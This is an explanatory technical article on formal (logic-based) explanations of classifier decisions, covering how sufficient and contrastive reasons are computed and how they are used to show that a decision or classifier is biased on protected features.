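# Formal explanations of classifier decisions and their use in fairness analysis

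## What is a formal explanation of a classifier's decision?

A classifier is a rule or program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applications into "approve" and "decline". A formal explanation of a decision is a small set of facts about the case that provably guarantees the decision, whatever the remaining facts are. Most tools for explaining machine-learning models estimate how much each fact mattered, usually by testing the model on a sample of other cases. A formal explanation comes from a logical description of the model, and it holds for every possible case that shares those facts.

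These explanations are useful for studying fairness. Under law and ethics, certain decisions should not depend on some facts about a person, such as race or sex. When one of those facts appears in the set of facts that settles a decision, an auditor has reason to investigate whether the model uses it and, depending on the definitions, may have proof that it does.

### The classifier as a function

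A classifier's *features* are the facts it receives. An *instance* is one case, described by a value for each feature. The *feature space*, written F, contains every combination of feature values, including combinations that no real person has. A classifier is a function κ that assigns a class to each instance in F. These definitions don't depend on how the classifier was built or trained.

A model that computes probabilities can also be treated as a function from features to a decision. In *A Symbolic Approach to Explaining Bayesian Network Classifiers*, Shih, Choi and Darwiche (2018) use a model that estimates an applicant's chance of university admission from four yes-or-no features and admits anyone whose estimate is at least 0.5. A first-time applicant with work experience, a failed entrance exam and poor grades gets 0.2552, so the model rejects them. The explanation concerns the function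 from features to yes or no and doesn't refer to the probabilities used to compute it.

Darwiche and Hirth (2020), in *On The Reasons Behind Decisions*, give a smaller rule for admission to a college. It also has four yes-or-no features: good grades (G), a pass in the entrance exam (E), being male (M) and coming from a rich town (R). The rule admits applicants who have good grades and at least one of the other three:

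κ = G ∧ (E ∨ M ∨ R)

The signs ∧ and ∨ stand for "and" and "or", and ¬ for "not". M and R are *protected features*, meaning features on which the decision should not depend. Four yes-or-no features make sixteen possible instances, of which the rule admits seven. Four of the sixteen have good grades and a failed exam:

| Applicant | Good grades (G) | Passed exam (E) | Male (M) | Rich town (R) | Decision |
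|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bob | yes | no | yes | yes | admit |
| Scott | yes | no | yes | no | admit |
| Heather | yes | no | no | yes | admit |
| Nancy | yes | no | no | no | reject |

### Sufficient reasons

Take Bob, and ask which facts about him were enough to get him in. A set S of features is enough for an instance x if every instance that agrees with x on S receives the same class as x. In symbols:

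∀y ∈ F: (y_S = x_S) → κ(y) = κ(x)

Here x_S means x's values for the features in S. A *sufficient reason* is a set that passes this test and has no smaller subset that also passes.

Bob's good grades and his being male, {G, M}, form a sufficient reason for his admission. Four instances share those two values, since E and R can each take either value, and the rule admits all four. Neither feature is enough alone, because the rule rejects Nancy, who has good grades, and any man with poor grades. By the same check, {G, R} is also a sufficient reason, and there are no others. Any set without G fails because the rule rejects everyone with poor grades. A set with G but neither M nor R fails because of Nancy, who shares Bob's grades and his failed exam. {G, M, R} guarantees admission, but either M or R could be dropped.

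Rejections also have sufficient reasons. Nancy's only sufficient reason is {E, M, R}. She failed the exam, is not male and does not come from a rich town, and the rule rejects any applicant with those three values, whatever their grades. An explanation refers to the values that the instance actually has, so E in Nancy's reason means that she failed the exam.

Darwiche and Hirth prove that every decision has at least one sufficient reason. The full list of an instance's values guarantees its class, and one can remove values from the list until removing any more would lose that guarantee. Two instances whose decisions share a sufficient reason must be classified the same way.

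A sufficient reason has no unnecessary members, but it may still be longer than another sufficient reason for the same decision. In the university model of Shih and colleagues, an applicant with all four points in her favour has three sufficient reasons: work experience and good grades; work experience, a first application and the exam; and a first application, the exam and good grades. No member can be removed from any of these without losing the guarantee, but the first is shorter. *ExplAIner* (2026), which describes a language for querying classification models, therefore distinguishes three requests: for any set that guarantees the decision, for one from which no member can be removed, and for one with the fewest members.

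### Contrastive explanations

We can also ask what would have had to be different for the rule to reject Bob. A *contrastive explanation* is a set Y of features such that changing only the values of features in Y can flip the decision, and no proper subset of Y has this property.

Changing Bob's grades alone is enough to get him rejected, so {G} is a contrastive explanation. Changing only his sex turns him into Heather, and changing only his town turns him into Scott, both of whom the rule admits. Changing both sex and town turns him into Nancy, whom the rule rejects, so {M, R} is also a contrastive explanation. There are no others, because passing the exam could only have helped him.

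A contrastive explanation identifies which features to change to reverse a decision, but it doesn't specify their new values. A yes-or-no feature can change in only one way, but a feature with more values can change in several. In *On the Computation of Necessary and Sufficient Explanations*, Darwiche and Ji (2022) give an example in which grades can be low, medium or high. The classifier rejects an applicant with medium grades and a failed essay, and grades and essay together form a contrastive explanation. Changing them to high grades and a passed essay reverses the decision, but the applicant is still rejected with low grades and a passed essay.

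A counterfactual explanation, which is related but better known, gives the nearest instance with a different outcome, meaning the one with the fewest changed features. For Bob, that is a man with poor grades. An auditor who asked only for the nearest change would learn about grades, but not that changing Bob's sex and town together could also have led to his rejection.

Bob's two lists carry the same information, since each can be derived from the other. His contrastive explanations are {G} and {M, R}. A set that shares a member with both must contain G and at least one of M and R. The minimal such sets are {G, M} and {G, R}, which are his sufficient reasons. Conversely, the minimal sets that share a member with both {G, M} and {G, R} are {G} and {M, R}. Mathematicians call such sets minimal hitting sets.

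Suppose a set of features S does not guarantee the decision on x. Then some instance agrees with x on S but gets another class, so changing only features outside S can flip the decision, and some contrastive explanation lies wholly outside S. If S does guarantee the decision, no contrastive explanation can lie wholly outside it. S therefore guarantees the decision exactly when it shares a feature with every contrastive explanation, and the sufficient reasons are the minimal sets that do so. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the contrastive explanations are the minimal sets that share a feature with every sufficient reason.

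Ignatiev, Narodytska and colleagues proved this for classifiers in general in *From Contrastive to Abductive Explanations and Back Again* (2020). They observed that an instance's values contradict the claim that the model gives it some other class. A sufficient reason is a minimal set of values that produces the contradiction, and a contrastive explanation is a minimal set whose removal removes the contradiction. The result then followed from Raymond Reiter's work in the 1980s on finding the broken parts of a faulty device. One consequence that matters for audits is that a feature appears in some sufficient reason for a decision exactly when it appears in some contrastive explanation of it. In Bob's case, the exam appears in neither kind of explanation.

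### The complete reason and necessary features

Since a decision can have many sufficient reasons, Darwiche and Hirth join them all with "or" and call the result the *complete reason*. Bob's is

(G ∧ M) ∨ (G ∧ R), which simplifies to G ∧ (M ∨ R).

The complete reason for Bob's admission is the admission rule with the exam removed, because Bob failed the exam and it cannot be a reason he was admitted. Six of the seven instances that the rule admits satisfy this formula, and each of them shares a sufficient reason with Bob. The seventh is a woman from an ordinary town who has good grades and passed the exam. The rule admits her because of {G, E}, which does not hold for Bob. The complete reason therefore covers only the people admitted for reasons that also held for Bob.

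The simplified form can also be read as conditions joined by "and", here "G" and "M or R". These conditions match Bob's contrastive explanations, {G} and {M, R}, and Darwiche and Ji proved that this always happens. The same formula therefore gives both kinds of explanation, depending on whether it is written as an "or" of "ands" or as an "and" of "ors".

A feature is *necessary* for a decision if it appears in every sufficient reason. Good grades, for example, are necessary for Bob's admission. By the hitting-set argument, a feature is necessary exactly when it forms a contrastive explanation by itself. Neither of Bob's protected features is necessary, because he would still have been admitted if only his gender or only his hometown had been different. Yet each of his sufficient reasons contains one of the two, which makes the decision biased even though neither feature is necessary.

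Changing a necessary feature is also guaranteed to change the decision only if no other feature changes. Darwiche and Hirth give the rule (X ∧ Y ∧ Z) ∨ (¬X ∧ ¬Y ∧ Z), which accepts an instance when Z holds and X and Y agree. For an instance with all three features present, the only sufficient reason is {X, Y, Z}, so all three are necessary, and flipping X alone or Y alone leads to rejection. If both are flipped, the rule still accepts the instance, but the sufficient reason is now {¬X, ¬Y, Z}.

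### Where the idea came from, and its several names

Sufficient reasons can be defined using what the philosopher W. V. Quine called prime implicants, which he studied in the 1950s while looking for the shortest way to write a logical formula. An implicant of a formula is a combination of conditions that guarantees the formula is true, and it is prime if every condition in it is needed for that guarantee. The formula for admission has three prime implicants: G ∧ E, G ∧ M and G ∧ R. The formula for rejection has two: ¬G and ¬E ∧ ¬M ∧ ¬R. A sufficient reason for a decision is a prime implicant of that decision's formula that is true of the person. Two of the three prime implicants for admission are true of Bob, so his admission has two sufficient reasons.

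Shih and colleagues introduced prime implicants as explanations of classifier decisions in 2018. They worked with Bayesian networks, which compute probabilities from a diagram of linked variables, and translated each network into an equivalent decision diagram from which they could read off the explanations. One of their test models predicted a US congressman's party from sixteen votes. Its decision about one Republican had 30 explanations, and the two shortest each included nine of the sixteen votes.

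The method was specific to Bayesian networks, and the translated diagram can grow exponentially. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) defines the same kind of explanation using abduction, which is reasoning from an observation back to hypotheses that would account for it. The instance's feature values are the hypotheses, a logical encoding of the model is the background theory, and the model's output is the observation. An explanation is a minimal set of feature values that, together with the theory, entails the output. This definition covers any model that one can write as constraints for an automated reasoner, and the paper applies it to neural networks. The features do not have to be yes-or-no. One of the paper's toy models takes two whole numbers and outputs 2 if neither is above zero, and 1 otherwise. Given 3 and 2,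 it outputs 1, and each number alone is a sufficient reason.

In the survey *Logic-Based Explainability*, Marques-Silva (2024) treats the two approaches as equivalent but prefers abduction because it extends more easily to models with many classes or numerical outputs.

The two origins led to overlapping names. Shih and colleagues used "PI-explanation", where PI stands for prime implicant, and Darwiche and Hirth renamed it "sufficient reason". The line of work that began with abduction uses "abductive explanation" (AXp), alongside "contrastive explanation" (CXp) for the contrastive kind. "PI-explanation", "sufficient reason" and "abductive explanation" mean the same thing when no rules exclude combinations of features. AXp and CXp are the common terms in 2026, for example in *Formal Explanations for Linear Temporal Logic over Finite Traces* (2026). A "weak" explanation need not be minimal,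 so {G, M, R} is a weak abductive explanation of Bob's admission.

Two terms can mislead because their meanings vary between papers. Darwiche and Hirth use "necessary reason" for a sufficient reason that is the only one a decision has, while Darwiche and Ji, two years later, use it for a contrastive explanation. "PI-explanation" has a newer, stricter sense when some combinations of features cannot occur. Cooper and Bousdira (2026), in *Fairness of Classifiers in the Presence of Constraints between Features*, then also require that no other explanation cover all the same possible instances and more. There is some dispute over whether "abductive" is the right word, though it does not affect the definition. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026) defend the word in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*.

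### What the guarantee adds

A sufficient reason must guarantee the decision for every instance that matches it, and relaxing that requirement can change what an explanation reveals. Shih and colleagues compare their explanations with "anchors", sets of feature values that make the same decision highly likely rather than certain. The rule admits seven of the eight instances with good grades, so if all eight are equally likely, {G} is right 87.5 per cent of the time. A method with an 85 per cent threshold could therefore explain Bob's admission by his good grades alone. The one instance with good grades that the rule rejects, Nancy, differs from Bob only in her sex and town, so this explanation would omit the part of the rule that a fairness auditor wants to see.

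A similar loss can occur when a method checks only a sample. Létoffé and colleagues describe a version of the definition that replaces "every instance in the feature space" with "every instance in the sample". Checking this version requires no access to the model's internals and, for complex models, takes much less computation, but the guarantee covers only the sampled points. If the sample includes nobody like Nancy, {G} satisfies this version of the definition.

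The more familiar kind of explanation gives each feature a score for its importance. SHAP, the best-known tool, fixes the features at the person's values one at a time, measures how much each step changes the model's average output, and averages each feature's changes over all possible orders. With all sixteen applicants weighted equally, Bob's failed exam gets a score of −5/192, or about −0.03, although it is not part of any reason for his admission. The score correctly reflects that failing the exam lowers an applicant's chances when nothing else is known about them, but it does not show which facts settled Bob's case.

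The mismatch can be worse than a small stray score. In one example from Létoffé and colleagues, a model has two yes-or-no features and a numerical output. When feature 1 is present, the output is always 1. When feature 1 is absent, the output is 3/2 if feature 2 is present and −1/2 if it is not. For an instance with both features, {1} is the only sufficient reason and the only contrastive explanation. Fixing feature 1 first raises the average output from 3/4 to 1, while fixing it after feature 2 lowers the average from 5/4 to 1. These changes cancel, so feature 1 scores zero. Feature 2 scores 1/4, even though it cannot affect the output as long as feature 1 is present.

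## How is such an explanation computed?

The definition of a sufficient reason refers to every instance in the feature space. Bob's college has only sixteen possible applicants, so one can check them all by hand. Thirty yes-or-no features make more than a billion instances, and each further feature doubles the number. The two main ways to avoid checking them one by one are to run a short series of queries on a solver, or to translate the classifier into a circuit that gives all the reasons for a decision at once.

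### Deletion with a solver

A solver is a program that takes a list of logical conditions and either finds values that meet them all or proves that no such values exist. SAT solvers handle conditions on true-or-false variables. SMT solvers also handle arithmetic, such as a weighted sum that must exceed a threshold.

The analyst first writes the classifier as conditions of this kind. To find out whether a set S of x's values guarantees x's class, the solver then searches for an instance y with

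y_S = x_S and κ(y) ≠ κ(x)

To check whether a set of features S is enough to guarantee a classifier's decision, a solver searches for a counterexample, which is an instance that has the same values for S but receives a different decision. If the solver finds one, S is not enough. If it proves that there is none, S guarantees the decision.

The deletion algorithm repeats this search once for each feature:

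1. Start with S as the full list of the instance's values, which guarantees the decision trivially.
2. Take one feature out of S and search for a counterexample.
3. If there is one, put the feature back. If not, leave it out for good.
4. Go on to the next feature, until every feature has had its turn.

*On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions* (Sonna and Grastien, 2025) runs the algorithm on a credit applicant called Hawa. The model is a single-layer neural network trained on a simplified version of the German Credit data, which classes borrowers as good or bad risks. Every feature is 1 or 0. A numerical feature is 1 if its value is above the median, and a categorical feature is 1 if its value is the most frequent one. The network rates Hawa a good risk. An SMT encoding of its weights lets a solver search for counterexamples.

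| Step | Feature tested | Hawa's value | Counterexample? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Age | 1 | yes | keep |
| 2 | Gender | 0 | no | drop |
| 3 | Job | 0 | no | drop |
| 4 | Housing | 0 | no | drop |
| 5 | Savings | 0 | no | drop |
| 6 | Account balance | 1 | yes | keep |
| 7 | Credit amount | 0 | no | drop |
| 8 | Duration of last credit | 0 | yes | keep |
| 9 | Credit purpose | 1 | yes | keep |
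| 10 | Marital status | 1 | no | drop |

Ten searches reduce the ten features to four: age, account balance, duration and purpose. The other six can take 64 combinations of values, and the network rates the applicant a good risk for all of them. Hawa is a single woman borrowing for a car, a combination that never occurs in the data. The algorithm does not account for this because it searches the whole feature space.

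The search at step 1 shows that age is a necessary feature, meaning that it belongs to every sufficient reason for Hawa's rating. The other nine values were still in place, so the counterexample differs from her only in age. The search at step 6 also ended in "keep", but it doesn't show that her account balance is necessary. The algorithm had already dropped gender, job, housing and savings, so the counterexample may differ from Hawa in those features too, and another sufficient reason might not include her account balance.

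### Why the result is minimal, and why the order matters

S guarantees the decision at every stage, because the algorithm restores any feature whose removal would break the guarantee. The final set also contains no unnecessary features. When the algorithm tested a feature that it kept, such as Hawa's account balance, the solver found an instance of the other class that agreed with Hawa on every other feature then in S. S could only shrink after that, so the same instance agrees with her on every other feature in the final set. Removing the balance would therefore break the guarantee. Removing other features along with it would not help, because fixing fewer values allows more instances.

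The final set depends on the order of the tests. Suppose the algorithm tests Bob's grades first, then his exam, sex and town. It keeps his grades and drops his exam. It can also drop his sex, but it must then keep his town, so the result is {G, R}. If it tests his town before his sex, the result is {G, M}.

An auditor can use this by testing the protected features first. If the decision has a fair reason, meaning a sufficient reason with no protected feature, all the values in that reason are still in S during those tests, so the algorithm drops every protected feature. So if a protected feature remains, the decision has no fair reason. For Bob, one of the two protected features remains whichever is tested first.

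Each run returns one reason, which may not be the shortest. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), finding a minimal set takes a number of checks proportional to the number of features, while finding a set with the fewest members requires a separate optimisation. A similar loop finds contrastive explanations. It starts with every feature free to change, fixes them one at a time at the person's values, and frees a feature again only if fixing it would make a different class impossible.

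### Compiling the classifier into a circuit

Sometimes an auditor needs all the reasons for a decision. Darwiche and Hirth obtain them from a Decision-DNNF, a logical circuit built from "and" gates and "or" gates in which "not" applies only to single features. (DNNF stands for decomposable negation normal form.) The inputs of an "and" gate may not share any feature. Each "or" gate must split on one feature X and have the form

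(X ∧ μ) ∨ (¬X ∧ ν)

where μ is the condition that remains if X holds, and ν the condition that remains if it doesn't. The admission rule fits this pattern if the circuit splits first on the exam and then on sex:

κ = G ∧ (E ∨ (¬E ∧ (M ∨ (¬M ∧ R))))

Passing the exam or being male leaves nothing further to satisfy, so μ is simply "true" at both gates and does not appear.

The *consensus* step adds μ ∧ ν as a third input to every "or" gate. If both conditions hold, the value of X makes no difference, so the addition doesn't change which instances the circuit admits. The gate for sex becomes M ∨ (¬M ∧ R) ∨ R. The gate for the exam gets a copy of the gate for sex, without ¬E in front, as its third input.

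The *filtering* step then replaces every condition that is untrue of the person with "false". For Bob, those are E and ¬M. The gate for sex shrinks to M ∨ R. The gate for the exam becomes (¬E ∧ (M ∨ R)) ∨ (M ∨ R), which is just M ∨ R. What remains of the whole circuit is

G ∧ (M ∨ R)

This is Bob's complete reason. Without the consensus step, filtering would have left G ∧ ¬E ∧ M, which wrongly includes his failed exam and leaves out his home town.

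Consensus adds one "and" gate for each "or" gate, and filtering checks each input once, so both steps take time proportional to the size of the circuit. This holds even when there are too many sufficient reasons to list. For example, if a rule requires at least one feature from each of twenty pairs and a person has all forty features, then choosing one feature from each pair gives a sufficient reason. There are 2²⁰ such reasons, more than a million, but the circuit needs only one "or" gate for each pair.

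Many questions can be answered without the list. In a filtered circuit, each feature appears only in the form that is true of the person, and Darwiche and Hirth show that this makes several checks fast. Checking whether a given feature is necessary takes one pass through the circuit, as does checking whether the decision is biased.

The complete reason also avoids an error in the earlier method of Shih and colleagues, which worked from a *cover*, a set of prime implicants that is equivalent to the formula but may leave some prime implicants out. Darwiche and Hirth's example is the rule (X ∧ Z) ∨ (Y ∧ ¬Z), applied to an instance with all three features. The sufficient reasons are {X, Z} and {X, Y}, but a cover may omit X ∧ Y because it is redundant in the formula. If Z were a protected feature, an auditor who saw only {X, Z} would wrongly conclude that the decision was biased.

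Besides Decision-DNNFs, formulas written as an "and" of "ors" are suitable. In *On Quantifying Literals in Boolean Logic and Its Applications to Explainable AI*, Darwiche and Marquis (2021) show that the underlying operation is also fast on these formulas. They list Bayesian networks, random forests and some kinds of neural network among the classifiers that researchers have put into Boolean form.

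### What compilation costs

How long consensus and filtering take depends on the size of the circuit, which can be very large. *Circuit Representations of Random Forests with Applications to XAI* (Ji and Darwiche, 2026) deals with random forests, which consist of many decision trees that vote on the class, so the circuits have to express the majority vote.

A sorting network, a fixed arrangement of comparisons that puts any list in order, can count the trees' votes. Each tree supplies one input, which is true if the tree votes for the class in question. The network sorts the inputs so that the true ones come first. With eight trees, the fourth output is true exactly when at least four trees voted for the class. Since the larger of two truth values is their "or" and the smaller is their "and", the network is a circuit of "and" and "or" gates. Its size grows only slightly faster than the number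 of trees.

That circuit describes the forest, but explanations can't be computed from it in linear time. For that, Ji and Darwiche must also restrict how often a path through the circuit can test the same feature, and they know of no useful bound on how much computation this conversion takes. Their method takes more computation than a query to a solver, but it finds every reason rather than just one.

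The reported sizes before the conversion vary widely. For a forest of 100 trees with seven features and five classes, the circuit has 83,106 nodes. An older method that builds decision diagrams produced about 1.1 million nodes and took about 460 times as long. With 15 trees and 34 features, the new circuit has 504 nodes and the old diagram has 264,003. But on one data set with 100 trees, the older method's diagram is smaller, with 15 nodes compared with 4,100 for the new circuit.

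### Trees, forests and boosted trees

Some models don't require a solver. To test a set of values on a decision tree, a program only has to check whether any branch compatible with those values ends in another class. Audemard, Bellart and colleagues (2021), in *Trading Complexity for Sparsity in Random Forest Explanations*, state that a program can find a sufficient reason for a tree's decision in linear time. Reading off the path the instance takes is not enough, because the path can include values that the decision doesn't need. For example, if a tree for the admission rule tests the exam first, Bob's path includes his failed exam whether or not the decision depends on it.

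Models that add up weighted features and compare the total with a threshold are easy too. A program can give each free feature the value least favourable to the decision and check whether the total crosses the threshold. The same shortcut works for the admission rule because no good mark or advantage counts against an applicant. To test {G, M}, the program only needs to check a man with good grades who failed the exam and comes from an ordinary town.

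Random forests are harder because different trees can make up the majority for different instances. Audemard and colleagues prove that even checking whether a set of values guarantees a forest's decision is coNP-complete, so no known method is fast in every case. A SAT solver can do the check with one extra variable for each tree's vote and a condition that the votes form a majority. Solvers often work well on such problems in practice.

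The same paper offers a substitute that is faster to compute, the *majoritary reason*. The program drops a feature if more than half of the trees, checked separately, still guarantee the class without it. This takes polynomial time, and the remaining features guarantee the forest's decision, but some of them may be unnecessary. In the paper's example, three trees recognise a type of orchid from four features. Two features, fragrant flowers and one growth habit, are enough to guarantee the decision for a particular flower, but every majoritary reason for it has three. A protected feature's presence in a majoritary reason therefore doesn't prove that the decision needs it, since a full search might have removed it.

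Boosted trees compute a score by adding the trees' numerical outputs and a constant, instead of counting votes. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) describes how to encode them for a solver that handles linear arithmetic. Each path through a tree becomes a rule that sets the tree's output to the number at the path's end if the comparisons along the path hold. The survey on combinatorial optimisation also mentions an encoding for MaxSAT, a version of SAT that maximises the number of satisfied conditions.

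A small example from PyXAI's *Sufficient Reasons* shows why one cannot examine boosted trees separately. Three trees classify an instance with four features, and the prediction is class 1 if the sum of their outputs is positive. Once two of the features are fixed, the other two leave four possible cases, with sums of 0.9, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.9. The two fixed values therefore guarantee class 1, even though one tree contributes −0.4 in the second case and another contributes −0.3 in the third.

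### Neural networks

Researchers use a verifier, a solver specialised for neural networks, to test a set of values on a network. Bassan, Elboher and colleagues (2025) point out in *Explaining, Fast and Slow* that each query to the verifier is NP-complete. The deletion algorithm needs one query for every input. Most published timings are for images, where the inputs are pixels.

Bassan and colleagues reduce the computation by merging neurons that behave alike. The smaller network outputs a range that always contains the original network's output, so a set of pixels that guarantees the class in the smaller network also guarantees it in the original. If the guarantee fails, the program runs the counterexample through the original network. If the class changes there too, the pixel must stay in the set. Otherwise the merging was too coarse, and the program splits some neurons and tries again.

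An explanation took 122 seconds on average for handwritten digits (MNIST), about 20 minutes for small photographs (CIFAR-10) and nearly three hours for traffic signs (GTSRB). With the unmerged networks, each traffic sign took six and a half hours. Anchors, the sampling method, needed about a second or less, but at most a quarter of its explanations on any of the three data sets were sufficient.

Removing many pixels at once saves time, but it can be unsafe even when each pixel could be removed on its own. For example, the algorithm can drop either Bob's sex or his town, but not both. *FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) computes, for each pixel, an upper limit on how much changing it could help a rival class. It can then drop a batch of pixels if their limits add up to less than the winning class's guaranteed lead. Because the limits are cautious, the remaining set is always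 sufficient but may include unnecessary pixels, which a slower exact verifier can then remove.

The table gives average times in seconds on an Apple M2 Pro processor. VERIX+ is an earlier tool used both for comparison and for the exact stage.

| Network | VERIX+ alone | FAME without the exact stage | FAME followed by VERIX+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 13.9 | 8.8 | 13.7 |
| MNIST, convolutional | 56.7 | 5.6 | 33.8 |
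| GTSRB, fully connected | 56.2 | 5.3 | 9.3 |
| GTSRB, convolutional | 185.0 | 7.4 | 138.1 |

For the convolutional MNIST network, the exact stage removed about nine of an average 122 pixels. Boumazouza and colleagues also explained decisions of a residual network trained on CIFAR-10, and they believe this is the first formal explanation for a network of that complexity. These are still small networks, and Bassan and colleagues acknowledge that verification remains limited for state-of-the-art models.

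A more serious limit for fairness work is that the free pixels in these experiments may move only slightly from their original values. The guarantee therefore does not cover larger changes, such as a change from one sex to the other. Boumazouza and colleagues note that their method can handle discrete features, but they tested it on images. However, records about people usually have tens of features, not hundreds of pixels, so the deletion algorithm needs far fewer queries.

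### Software

PyXAI is a Python library from the CRIL laboratory at the University of Artois in France for explaining models made of decision trees. Its documentation lists sufficient reasons for boosted trees as still under development. For now, it offers "tree-specific" reasons, which also guarantee the decision but are easier to compute. *Formally Explaining Decision Tree Models with Answer Set Programming* (2026) instead uses a rule-based language for search problems to explain trees and forests. The averages it reports for random forests include only the runs that finished.

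Darwiche and Hirth name three programs that compile a logical formula into a Decision-DNNF, namely C2D, MiniC2D and D4. Explanation tools for neural networks usually rely on a separate verifier. VERIX+ uses Marabou, and Bassan and colleagues use CORA.

### What a solver's answer certifies

If the conditions given to a solver misdescribe the model, the explanation can be wrong even when the solver's proof is valid. This mistake is easy to make with numerical features, which tree-based models split into yes-or-no conditions such as "S is above 30" and "S is above 20". In *On the Computation of Example-Based Abductive Explanations for Random Forests*, Audemard, Lagniez and colleagues add a rule that the first condition implies the second. Without it, the solver could return a counterexample in which S is above 30 but not above 20, and the algorithm would keep a feature because of an impossible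 case.

An auditor can check a counterexample from the solver by running the real model on it. This is worth doing when the feature at stake is protected, because a false counterexample could make a model look biased when it isn't. The answer that no counterexample exists is harder to confirm because it covers a vast number of instances, but many solvers can write out a proof for a separate program to check. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) presents checkers that are themselves formally verified. For calculations with rounding, these checkers support only the usual rule of rounding to the nearest value and mark anything else "not certified".

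If a solver runs out of time, the program can leave the untested features in the set, which keeps the guarantee but loses minimality. When Bassan and colleagues stopped the ordinary deletion algorithm after 100 seconds on MNIST, an average of 409 pixels remained, compared with 204 with their own method. In an audit, a protected feature left over in this way would not count as evidence of bias.

Rounding causes a subtler mismatch. Verifiers often treat a model as a function of exact real numbers, but computers store most numbers approximately, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. In standard double precision, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives slightly more than 0.6, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 first gives 0.6. A model that approves scores above 0.6 would approve an applicant using the first order and reject the same applicant using the second. Szász, Bánhelyi and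 Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, prove that a guarantee about the exact model need not hold for the version that runs on a computer.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) describes a verifier that accounts for rounding in its own calculations. It rounds every operation in the most pessimistic direction, so that rounding errors cannot invalidate a proof about the network in exact arithmetic. Users can switch this off for speed. Other verifiers account for rounding in the network itself, as *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) notes, although many still assume exact arithmetic throughout.

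## When do the reasons for a decision show that it was biased?

Both of Bob's sufficient reasons, {G, M} and {G, R}, contain a protected feature. What that proves depends on what counts as bias, and Darwiche and Hirth define bias without mentioning explanations. A decision is *biased* if changing only protected features could change it. Writing N for the set of unprotected features, the decision on x is biased if some instance y satisfies

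y_N = x_N and κ(y) ≠ κ(x)

A classifier is biased if it makes at least one biased decision somewhere in the feature space. Bias in this sense can help a person as well as harm them. The admission rule's bias helps Bob and harms Nancy.

### Biased decisions

Darwiche and Hirth prove that a decision is biased exactly when every sufficient reason for it contains at least one protected feature. A decision with even one fair reason, meaning a sufficient reason with no protected features, is therefore unbiased.

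The proof uses the set N of x's unprotected values. The decision on x is unbiased when everyone who shares these values gets the same class, which means that N guarantees the decision. If the decision has a fair reason, meaning a sufficient reason with no protected feature, that reason is a subset of N, so N also guarantees the decision. Conversely, if N guarantees the decision, some subset of N is a sufficient reason, and it is fair because N contains no protected feature.

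Bob's admission is biased because he has no fair reason. Nancy is the instance y in the definition. The theorem doesn't require the same protected feature to appear in every reason, and no single protected feature appears in all of Bob's.

A test that changes one protected feature at a time therefore misses Bob's case, because it compares him only with Heather and Scott, whom the rule also admits. *Feature Relevancy, Necessity and Usefulness* (Capdevielle and Cifuentes, 2025) proposes a score for ranking features that has the same gap. The score counts the instances whose class would change if only that feature changed. Those instances are Scott and Nancy for sex, and Heather and Nancy for home town. Bob is in neither count, although his decision is biased.

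The decisions on all four of these applicants are biased. The applicants have the same grades and exam result but don't all get the same decision, so changing only protected features could change the decision for any of them. The rule's other twelve decisions are unbiased because it admits everyone who has good grades and passed the exam, and rejects everyone with poor grades, whatever their sex or town.

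Equivalently, a decision is biased exactly when one of its contrastive explanations contains only protected features. If changing some protected features can flip the decision, then a minimal set of them that can do so is a contrastive explanation. The converse follows directly from the definition. For Bob, the explanation with only protected features is {M, R}.

An auditor who has compiled the classifier into a circuit can also work from the complete reason. Darwiche and Hirth replace every unprotected condition in it with "true" and check whether the result holds for everyone. Bob's complete reason, G ∧ (M ∨ R), becomes M ∨ R. This is false for a woman from an ordinary town, so the decision is biased.

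### What one reason proves about the whole classifier

Lisa has good grades, passed the exam and comes from a rich town. The rule admits her, and the sufficient reasons for this decision are {G, E} and {G, R}. Since {G, E} is a fair reason, her admission is unbiased. But {G, R} contains the protected feature R, which proves that the classifier is biased.

Darwiche and Hirth also prove the general theorem that a classifier is biased exactly when some sufficient reason for one of its decisions contains a protected feature. One direction follows from the theorem about decisions, since a biased classifier makes at least one biased decision, and every sufficient reason for that decision contains a protected feature.

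For the other direction, suppose the decision on x has a sufficient reason S that contains protected features.

1. Take the protected features out of S. Because S was minimal, the rest is not enough to guarantee the decision, so some instance z agrees with x on the rest of S but gets another class.
2. Change z's values for the protected features in S to x's values, and call the result y. Now y agrees with x on all of S, so it gets x's class.
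3. The instances y and z differ only in protected features and get different classes. The decisions on both are therefore biased.

The proof finds two such people when applied to Lisa's reason {G, R}. Taking out R leaves {G}, which doesn't guarantee admission because the rule rejects Nancy. Heather differs from Nancy only in having a rich home town, and the rule admits her. Lisa's explanation therefore shows that the rule treats Heather and Nancy differently because of where they come from, even though it would admit anyone with Lisa's grades and exam result.

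Whether an explanation reveals a classifier's bias depends on whose decision the auditor explains. Darwiche and Hirth give another admission rule, in which only the rich home town is protected. It also considers work experience (W) and whether this is a first application (F):

κ = (E ∧ F ∧ (G ∨ W)) ∨ (E ∧ ¬F ∧ R) ∨ (G ∧ R ∧ W)

An applicant called Robin has all five features. Robin's admission has five sufficient reasons: {E, F, G}, {E, F, W}, {E, G, R}, {E, R, W} and {G, R, W}. Two of them are fair, so the decision is unbiased, but the three that contain R prove that the classifier is biased. Another applicant, April, differs from Robin only in coming from an ordinary town. The rule also admits her, but the only sufficient reasons for her admission are {E, F, G} and {E, F, W}, so an auditor who looked only at her case would find no sign of the bias.

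The decision would be biased if Robin had applied before. There would then be four sufficient reasons for admission, all containing R, and the rule would reject an applicant with the same record from an ordinary town.

### The dispute over a refused loan

The two sides in a complaint can disagree because a biased decision is different from a biased classifier. *Towards Formal Fairness in Machine Learning* (Ignatiev, Cooper and colleagues, 2020) describes a hypothetical bank whose model refuses a loan to anyone who is unemployed and to every woman. The model refuses an unemployed woman, who wants to know whether her sex was the reason.

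The bank can reply that it would have refused her even if she had been a man. She can reply that the refusal has two explanations, because the model refuses all unemployed people and also refuses all women. Both sides are right about the facts. Her sufficient reasons are {unemployed} and {woman}, and either alone would have led to the refusal.

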